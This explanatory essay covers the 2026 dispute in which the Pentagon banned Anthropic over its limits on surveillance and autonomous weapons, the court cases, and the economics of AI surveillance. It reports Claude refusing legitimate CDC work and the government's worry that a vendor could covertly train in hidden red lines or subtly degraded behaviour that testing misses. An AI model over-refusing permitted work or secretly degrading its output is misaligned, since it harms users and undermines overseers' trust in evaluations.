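# Should an AI vendor be able to restrict military use of its models? The debate over the Anthropic ban

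## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company. The order followed months of contract talks between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its conditions but still barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The ban started a debate that was still going on in December 2026 over whether a private company should be able to set such limits for a military and, if not, who should set them.

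Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to produce responses much like a person's. With access to other software, it can also carry out long tasks without a user directing each step. A vendor is a company that supplies a model to a customer, directly or through a contractor. Vendors usually attach a usage policy, which is a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses of the model. The Pentagon instead demands a term called "any lawful use" (or "all lawful uses"), which would let it use a model for anything the law permits, with no added limits from the vendor. One of Anthropic's two limits concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

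The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the events. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic and her commentary leans that way, but the two sides agreed on the dates and documents, and neither disputed the other facts she set out except where she noted otherwise.

### How the military came to use Claude

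US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through other companies. According to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Anthropic worked as a subcontractor to Palantir, a data analytics firm that supplies the military. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations the same year, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

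In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. These too ran on partners' platforms, and the partners agreed to Claude Gov's usage policy. By January 2026 that policy was much looser than the one for commercial customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But every version ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

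For most of 2025 the limits caused no visible trouble. After an 18-month review, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects. In June the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, approved Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into work across the department. In August Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

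Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. So when the relationship broke down, the Pentagon had to replace a working system as well as end a contract.

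### The demand for "any lawful use"

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop the two limits.

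From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Amodei argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and they exchanged draft contract language. Amodei based his case largely on Claude's capabilities and limits. He wrote that, based on its training and testing, Anthropic had no confidence that Claude could handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he thought AI made things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. In a January 15 email, he said the proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. He offered more than once to help move Claude off the Pentagon's systems if the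 department preferred another vendor.

Michael had a different impression. In a court declaration, he recalled a December 4 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He considered this an "approval role" in military operations. Lin treated it as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. The two readings can be reconciled, since the Pentagon could get an exception but only if Anthropic granted it.

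On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and the directors of defense agencies (Department of War, 2026), he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The instruction appeared in a section on "responsible AI" headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." Until then Michael had been bargaining with one vendor over one platform, but exempting Anthropic would now mean departing from a policy the secretary had set for all AI vendors.

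Both sides also argued their case in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against abuses of AI inside democracies, including surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on February 12 he gave an interview on the subject to the *New York Times*. Hegseth, in remarks that the press connected with the Anthropic talks, said the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars." In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that, according to a senior official, the department was considering ending the relationship. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI for the same term, and wanted it to cover weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by late February Anthropic was the only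 one of the four not supplying the military's new internal network.

### Ultimatum and refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her description of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." But he said the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over the department. By Heck's account, he did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

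Hegseth then set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If Anthropic had not accepted "all lawful uses" by then, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. The designation is a formal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility that the government might instead make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defense.

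Amodei publicly refused on February 26. His statement opened with Anthropic's record of working for the military and conceded that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions." He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict its technology case by case. It asked to keep two exceptions, both for uses that its Pentagon contracts had never included. As far as Anthropic knew, the exceptions had not slowed the military's use of its models.

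He objected to mass domestic surveillance because it was "incompatible with democratic values," and argued that where it was still legal, that was because the law had not caught up with AI. For example, the government buys records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense," but that present AI systems were too unreliable to run them and the necessary guardrails did not exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

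Amodei also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, but he acknowledged the Pentagon's right to choose other contractors and promised a smooth handover if it did.

The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* quotes him calling the story "fake" and blaming "leftists in the media" for spreading it. He wrote that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but did not spell out what those were. He objected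 to a vendor deciding, and *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reports him saying that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions* quotes a post in which Michael called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex" who wanted personal control of the US military.

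The two sides' stated positions were close. The Pentagon said it did not want to do what Anthropic wanted to forbid, and Anthropic said it did not want to run military operations. They disagreed about the law, since Parnell called mass surveillance illegal while Amodei thought some of it was legal. They also disagreed about whether a promise to obey the law was enough, or whether Anthropic could require more of the Pentagon.

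### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United States would never let "a radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights, and that this decision belonged to the commander in chief and the people he appoints. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and of putting American lives at risk. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that already depended on it. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply if it did not help during the phase-out, and warned of civil and criminal consequences.

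A little over an hour later, Hegseth followed with a post on X accusing Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal." He repeated that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and wrote that the company's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. He called the decision final and said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the department moved to "a better and more patriotic service."

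Anthropic replied that the designation was "legally unsound" and would set a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government, according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026). Agencies had already begun to comply. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude that Friday, and State Department officials passed on instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week. OpenAI had announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

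Michael set out the formal case against Anthropic afterwards, in a four-page memorandum he wrote on March 2. He said that during the talks a manageable business negotiation had become "an unacceptable national security threat." He complained that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had claimed the approval role that he remembered from December, and had used the negotiations for publicity. He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active military operation. His later declaration shows that this complaint concerned a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a Pentagon software supplier. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, which the company says it cannot do.

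Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, relying on two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 (Section 3252) and 41 U.S.C. 4713 (Section 4713). The first applies only to the Pentagon, while federal agencies generally can use the second. Anthropic received its letter under Section 3252 on March 4. That morning, Michael sent Amodei a revised contract draft with a note saying he thought the two sides were "very close here."

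The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post, which had forbidden military contractors to deal with Anthropic in any way. The letter shut Anthropic out only of Pentagon purchases that involve national security systems, whether as a contractor or a subcontractor. On March 5, Anthropic's chief executive told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that a company with a Pentagon contract could still use Claude for its other work. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked, angry internal post about the Pentagon and OpenAI, announced that Anthropic would go to court, and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. The same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's leadership to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by about September 1.

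### Where things stand in December 2026

The removal took slightly longer than that. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, the Palantir system the military uses in its operations, had switched months earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he was not a neutral judge. He also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model," whoever made it. On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

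Parts of the government still dealt with Anthropic. In April, Amodei had discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials over Mythos, a new Anthropic model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. News reports from around that time, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited in its order, indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model.

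Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because challenges under the two statutes must be filed separately, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. On August 27 Lin held that Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the Section 3252 designation were illegal. On September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under Section 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that it probably will, since it has reversed several panel rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States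 Department of War*. A win there would not by itself put Claude back on the Pentagon's systems, since, as Lin noted in ruling for Anthropic, nobody disputes that the Pentagon is free to buy its AI from someone else.

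## What a vendor can enforce once its model is deployed

Hegseth and Michael accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. A veto could mean that Anthropic could stop Claude from carrying out a task, or only that the Pentagon would break a contract if it went ahead without the company's consent. Anthropic's contracts gave it the right to object to two uses. The two sides disagreed about how much practical control the company had beyond that right.

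A vendor can restrict the use of its model by training it to refuse some requests, running safeguards that check incoming requests, writing limits into the contract, or changing or withdrawing the model. Anthropic has much more control over the commercial version of Claude than it had over Claude Gov. Most of the public detail comes from sworn statements by its chief science officer and its head of public sector. Both had an interest in playing down the company's control, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated their account as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against it.

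### The layers of restriction

Restrictions trained into a model are part of it, so they still work on a classified network that the vendor cannot reach. But training only gives a model tendencies, so it may refuse a legitimate request or comply with one that its developers wanted it to refuse. The risk is greater when a model works through a long task with little supervision.

Anthropic trained Claude Gov differently from the commercial version, partly so that it would refuse less. According to Anthropic's April appeals court brief, *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), commercial Claude may decline to work with classified material, while Claude Gov was trained to handle it. In its announcement of the models, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had built them on feedback from government customers and had put them through the same safety testing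 as its other models. Claude Gov could presumably still refuse some requests. But its training evidently did not guarantee that it would refuse every request the usage policy barred, since the district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that policy.

The second kind of restriction works while someone is using the model. Commercial Claude runs with safeguards that look for activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes step in. Claude Gov had only a limited version, which gave each prompt a risk score and recorded it. It could not block a request or change Claude's answer, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Nor could the company operate or read any other monitoring system on the Pentagon's side. (OpenAI's Pentagon deal reportedly included a "safety layer," which Amodei called "safety theater" in his leaked post.)

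Anthropic can back up its usage policy with real-time safeguards on commercial Claude, but for Claude Gov it had only the contract and could not directly see how the Pentagon was using the model. A contract can still deter violations. A partner that knowingly broke the policy would risk a lawsuit or the loss of a supplier, so its own lawyers might stop a use that Anthropic never heard about.

Anthropic's power to change or withdraw Claude Gov was the most disputed point. Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the model might "drift," getting worse as Anthropic fed it new data. According to the executives' statements, Anthropic could not get into a model, alter it or shut it down after handing it over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and a deployed model does not change by itself. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told the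 appeals court it had no "kill switch."

Anthropic could change Claude Gov only by training a new model to replace it entirely, and the Pentagon decided whether to accept the replacement. Before any new version went into use, the Pentagon and the companies that ran the cloud servers tested its security and behavior. They gave it prompts that resembled real work and compared the results with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests, though it answered questions and responded to feedback.

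The company could, however, stop supplying new versions or decline to renew an agreement, which would put pressure on a customer that depends on the product. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) reported in February that the military might need three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool back on its classified networks, according to people familiar with the dispute. But the pressure would build slowly, because the Pentagon's existing copy of Claude would keep running.

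### A barred request on a classified network

Suppose an analyst at a military intelligence agency is using Claude Gov through a contractor's platform. Anthropic expected the model to be used for intelligence analysis, among other uses, according to The Washington Times (2025). The analyst asks Claude to combine the location records of thousands of Americans and work out each person's daily routine. Suppose also that this request falls under Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance.

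Claude might refuse because of its training. The analyst could then reword the request or turn to another tool, and Anthropic would not know. If Claude complied, the monitoring safeguard might give the prompt a high risk score, but it could not interrupt the work.

Only people with access to the government's side of the system could see the request or stop it. They would include the analyst's colleagues, the network's administrators and perhaps the contractor. A supervisor might stop it because the agency's own rules forbid the task, or the contractor might because it had agreed to the usage policy.

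Anthropic would learn of the request later only if somebody told it, or if the press, a lawsuit or an official investigation revealed it. Its security clearance would make it easier for officials to tell the company but would not entitle it to see the logs. If Anthropic did find out, the agency would already have the results. The company could respond as it would to any breach of contract, by complaining, going to court or refusing to supply new versions. Since it was the platform partner that had agreed to the usage policy, a claim would probably be against the partner, and Anthropic would need classified records it did not hold to prove its case.

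The outcome could be quite different if the analyst were using commercial Claude on servers that Anthropic controlled. The company's safeguards could flag the request and perhaps block it. Anthropic could also suspend the account, or switch to a new version of the model without waiting for the customer to test it. In Amodei's February 26 statement, Anthropic said it had used this sort of power to shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to abuse Claude. It had also cut off firms linked to the party, giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue. It could not have watched for abuse in the same way on a classified Pentagon network. A vendor's ability to enforce its limits may therefore depend more on where the model runs than on how strictly the contract is worded.

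### The government's evidence of a veto

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work, and during the contract talks it told the Pentagon that the problem was "now almost resolved." The district court saw no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

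The incident shows that a vendor's built-in restrictions can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work, and that a customer may need the vendor's help to remove them. A military unit in the middle of an operation may not be able to wait for that help, even if a public health agency can. However, the incident is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything, and the CDC was not using Claude Gov.

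The appeals court gave this kind of problem more weight than the district court did. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it does not want the model to do, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The term "government users" covers the CDC as well as the military, and refusals by the commercial version are weak evidence of how often Claude Gov refused. Still, these refusals are the best evidence that a vendor can obstruct a customer without a kill switch, since a refusal stops the work, at least for a while, whatever the contract allows.

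Michael bases his claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" on the real-time call that, in his account, the Pentagon would have to make to get an exception. If the Pentagon made such a call during an operation and Anthropic said no, Claude Gov would work exactly as before, and officials would have to give up the use or breach the contract. If Anthropic said yes, the contract would no longer prohibit the use. But if Claude itself was refusing the task, Anthropic's permission would not change the model's training.

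So the call would give Anthropic power only to the extent that the Pentagon and its contractors kept their agreements. That may be considerable power, because contractors in particular have reason to keep them. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the district court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential AI system. Thayer filed a brief on the Pentagon's side and works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. His argument is stronger than the claim about shutting Claude off, because it does not depend on technical access. Commanders who can plan around a known limit still cannot plan around a phone call whose outcome they do not know. Anthropic's case is therefore weakest when its two limits are unclear enough that someone has to decide whether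 a particular operation falls under them.

Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court opinion, news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working." Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

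The government's records do not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or whether Claude could do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. A military customer would understandably dislike such a question from a supplier during an operation, but the episode is weak evidence that Anthropic had control over Claude. If the company had been able to see how the military was using its model, it would have had less need to ask a contractor.

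### The "black box" concern

Michael also warned in his memorandum that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party," with possible hidden biases or backdoors. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are hard to understand. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a system or change what it does. Large language models are mostly black boxes even to their developers, because their behavior comes from training rather than from written rules that someone can check.

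The government changed its account of the danger. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern." They were worried about "model poisoning," meaning that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to follow the company's own moral and policy judgments.

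Lin took the shift as a sign that the government's stated reasons were not its real ones. Whatever the Pentagon's motive, the new argument could still be right, and it is harder to answer than the original. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," and Judge Gregory Katsas said the government would still worry that the model was unpredictable. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, said the software might contain red lines "that the government isn't aware of." Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. But the Pentagon can approve a new version without knowing everything that training has put into it.

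The majority did not think the Pentagon could realistically avoid new versions by keeping the one it had already tested. Bot Mutiny quotes the judges as writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." AI models improve so quickly that a military that stopped replacing them would soon be using outdated ones. Each replacement gives the vendor another chance to shape how the model behaves.

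The danger depends largely on the testing. If Anthropic trained a new Claude Gov to openly refuse to help with some kind of operation, testers who tried relevant prompts would probably notice. They might miss a model that gave slightly worse answers on certain subjects, or that behaved differently only in rare circumstances, because nobody can test every situation. The government had a plausible worry but no evidence for it. It did not show that its existing tests were inadequate, and it did not claim to have found tampering when it audited the Anthropic software it already had.

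Anthropic argued in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and then undermined the system in secret, instead of fighting over the contract in public. This is a persuasive answer to the suggestion that the company was a hostile agent, but less so to the fear that a company with strong principles might act on them, which the majority found reasonable. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas's description of that fear, which was that Anthropic might change Claude's design to keep it from doing work that the Pentagon considered both necessary and allowed under the contract.

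A contract for "any lawful use" would not remove that possibility. It would take away the vendor's right to object, but the vendor would still train the model. The government's lawyers acknowledged that the Pentagon was worried about hidden changes regardless of its contractual rights. They also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon has the same problem with every company that trains a model for it, but its lawyers said Anthropic's case differed because the department no longer trusted the company.

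## The limit on mass surveillance of Americans

Parnell and Amodei disagreed about whether mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. Both could be right, because US law has no general category called mass surveillance. A commentary in Lawfare, which covers national security law, pressed Anthropic on this point. Its author knew of no law against filming car traffic from satellites or airplanes, which is surveillance on a mass scale, but called targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants "wildly illegal." Anthropic's limit adds nothing to the law on that kind of wiretapping. It matters only where the government may lawfully gather or study data about huge numbers of Americans.

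### What the government may already do

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches of their "persons, houses, papers, and effects," and police generally need a judge's warrant to search. Under the Supreme Court's "third-party doctrine," this protection mostly ends once people give information to someone else. The Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes the ruling in *Smith* that nobody has a "legitimate expectation of privacy" in what he voluntarily hands over.

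The court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about phone companies' records of which cell towers a phone connects to. As the law firm Wiley explains in *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026), the justices held that collecting as little as seven days of these records was a search, because the records reveal so much and people can hardly live without a phone.

On June 29, 2026, four months after the ban on Anthropic, the court widened the exception in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to produce data on phones that were in a given area at a given time. The court ruled 6–3 that this too was a search. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), from the UNC School of Government, explains that the case involved a few hours of records from Google, whereas *Carpenter* involved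 days or months of records from a phone company. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do," The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the robber had no expectation of privacy in the data.

In both cases the police had compelled a company to hand over records, and neither ruling settled whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information," and a government lawyer could argue that a purchase is not a demand. A court might well reply that the records reveal just as much either way. Until one does, agencies can keep reading the rulings as covering only records the government compels a company to hand over.

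Congress has not closed the gap. The Stored Communications Act limits what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it usually doesn't cover brokers that buy data from apps. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing supporting Anthropic from two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, gives the fullest account of the resulting trade. Brokers gather data from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records, then build and sell profiles of individuals. Government agencies spend millions of dollars on this data.

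The Pentagon is one of the buyers. In a January 2021 memorandum, its Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years, since about the time of *Carpenter*. It kept the American data in a separate database, which staff could search with the approval of the agency's own officials. According to the memorandum, officials had approved such searches five times. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Another supplier, X-Mode, got its data from code in phone apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.

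Several parts of the Pentagon have also bought "netflow" records, which can show what websites a person visits. The buyers include the National Security Agency (NSA) and the counterintelligence and security agency that cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work.

Internal rules restrict what Pentagon intelligence agencies may do with information about Americans. DoD Manual 5240.01 (2016), the department's main manual on the subject, allows them to collect it only if they have an authorized mission and one of several listed grounds. One of those grounds is that the information is publicly available, which the manual defines to include anything the public can buy. In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence added a policy framework for commercial data. These rules may prevent a good deal of abuse, but they do not require a judge's approval for a purchase, and the executive branch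 can rewrite them.

Intelligence agencies also pick up Americans' messages while spying on foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and Executive Order 12333 covers much of the spying done outside the country. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers, says roughly that the government may not set out to gather Americans' data in bulk, but may keep what it obtains "incidentally" and later search it for a particular person. Scott, who directs surveillance oversight work at the privacy group EPIC, considers these stored messages and the purchased data loopholes that AI makes more dangerous, and wants Congress to close both.

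### Why Anthropic thinks AI changes the problem

Anthropic's argument does not require the government to collect anything new, only to combine records that it can already buy.

Suppose a broker sells a file of phone locations without names. If a phone is at one address at night and another on weekdays, its owner probably lives at the first and works at the second. Property records or a staff directory may then supply the name. An analyst can then look for visits to a clinic, a mosque or a union hall, and compare them with the person's browsing and social media posts. In a 2021 case about aerial surveillance of Baltimore that the ACLU and CDT cite, a federal appeals court observed that a few points of location history are almost always enough to identify someone.

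A competent analyst could do this for one person in an afternoon, but no agency has enough analysts to do it for a whole city. Ordinary software such as Locate X can sort locations without a large language model. The remaining evidence is harder to process because it is in messages, posts and images, which keyword search handles badly. As the guest post points out, a dissident can escape a search for his name if people avoid writing it, but a language model can still work out whom they mean, across every message in a database. The post suggests that an agency could use such a model to give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

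Someone The Hill interviewed said the limit on surveillance used to be collection and "is now on analysis capabilities." If this is right, surveillance law has a weakness its drafters had little reason to consider. Most of the rules govern how the government gets information, and far fewer govern what it may infer from information it already has. A shortage of staff to analyze that information used to provide some of the protection that the law does not.

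The government's own advisers saw part of the problem before AI models could do this kind of reading. Anthropic cited a January 2022 report to the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. The report warned that commercial data "can be misused to pry into private lives." It also observed that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, and that smartphones had produced the same result. The report strongly supports Anthropic's description of the data because it comes from inside the intelligence community, but it does not show that an agency is using AI to profile the population.

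An AI system would also make mistakes, which could do as much harm as its successes. If a model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand as a threat, a search of 200 million adults would produce 200,000 false suspects. An agency with too few people to do the reading may also have too few to check the results.

### The cost of watching every camera

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and technology, estimates in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* what it would cost for an AI model to supply the missing labor by watching every security camera in the United States. He assumes that there are 100 million cameras and that the model checks one still image from each every ten seconds. Each image takes up 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process data and vendors charge for it. An open-source model that can interpret images costs about 10 cents per million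 input tokens.

At one image every ten seconds and 1,000 tokens per image, each camera produces about 3.15 billion tokens a year. Processing them at 10 cents per million tokens costs $315. For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion a year, which matches Patel's "about 30 billion dollars." The number of cameras is uncertain, however. Employees of OpenAI and Google, in a brief supporting Anthropic, put it at about 70 million in 2018, which would lower the cost to $22 billion.

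Patel then assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a later study from the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest when a level of ability is new. Two years after a model first reaches that level, the cost is falling only 4.7-fold a year. Describing a street scene is not a new ability, so the slower rate may be the better guide here.

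| Years after the first estimate | 10-fold yearly fall (Patel) | 13-fold yearly fall (Roodman and Bye, average) | 4.7-fold yearly fall (Roodman and Bye, after two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 1 | $3.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2 | $315 million | $187 million | $1.4 billion |
| 3 | $32 million | $14 million | $304 million |
| 4 | $3.2 million | $1.1 million | $65 million |

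The final number depends heavily on the rate, but a large federal agency could afford the cost after four years even at the slowest rate, so the choice has little effect on the argument. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games of skill, so the price of interpreting video may not fall at exactly the same pace.

Patel's estimate also covers only one part of a surveillance system. Most cameras belong to homeowners, shops and local governments, on thousands of unconnected systems, and many store their footage on site. The government would need the owners' consent, a purchase or a court order to access the cameras, and would then have to pay to connect them. It would also need some way to match faces across cameras. The estimate includes the cost of feeding images into the model but not the cost of the text it produces. One image every ten seconds would miss many people walking past.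 An image every second would cost ten times as much, although one year of falling prices at Patel's rate would offset the increase.

Storage could become the larger expense. If each image were 100 kilobytes, a year of images from all the cameras would fill about 32 billion gigabytes. At an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte per month, keeping them all would cost $3.8 billion a year, far more than the AI would cost after the first two years at Patel's rate. The agency could avoid most of that expense by keeping only the model's written notes, and it could spend less on the AI by skipping images in which nothing moves.

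The calculation shows that the cost of monitoring people will probably stop being an obstacle to mass surveillance. Access, engineering and law would remain obstacles, so it does not show that the government could soon watch the whole country. Patel understates the law when he writes that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with a third party. *Carpenter* had already made an exception, and *Chatrie* has since expanded it.

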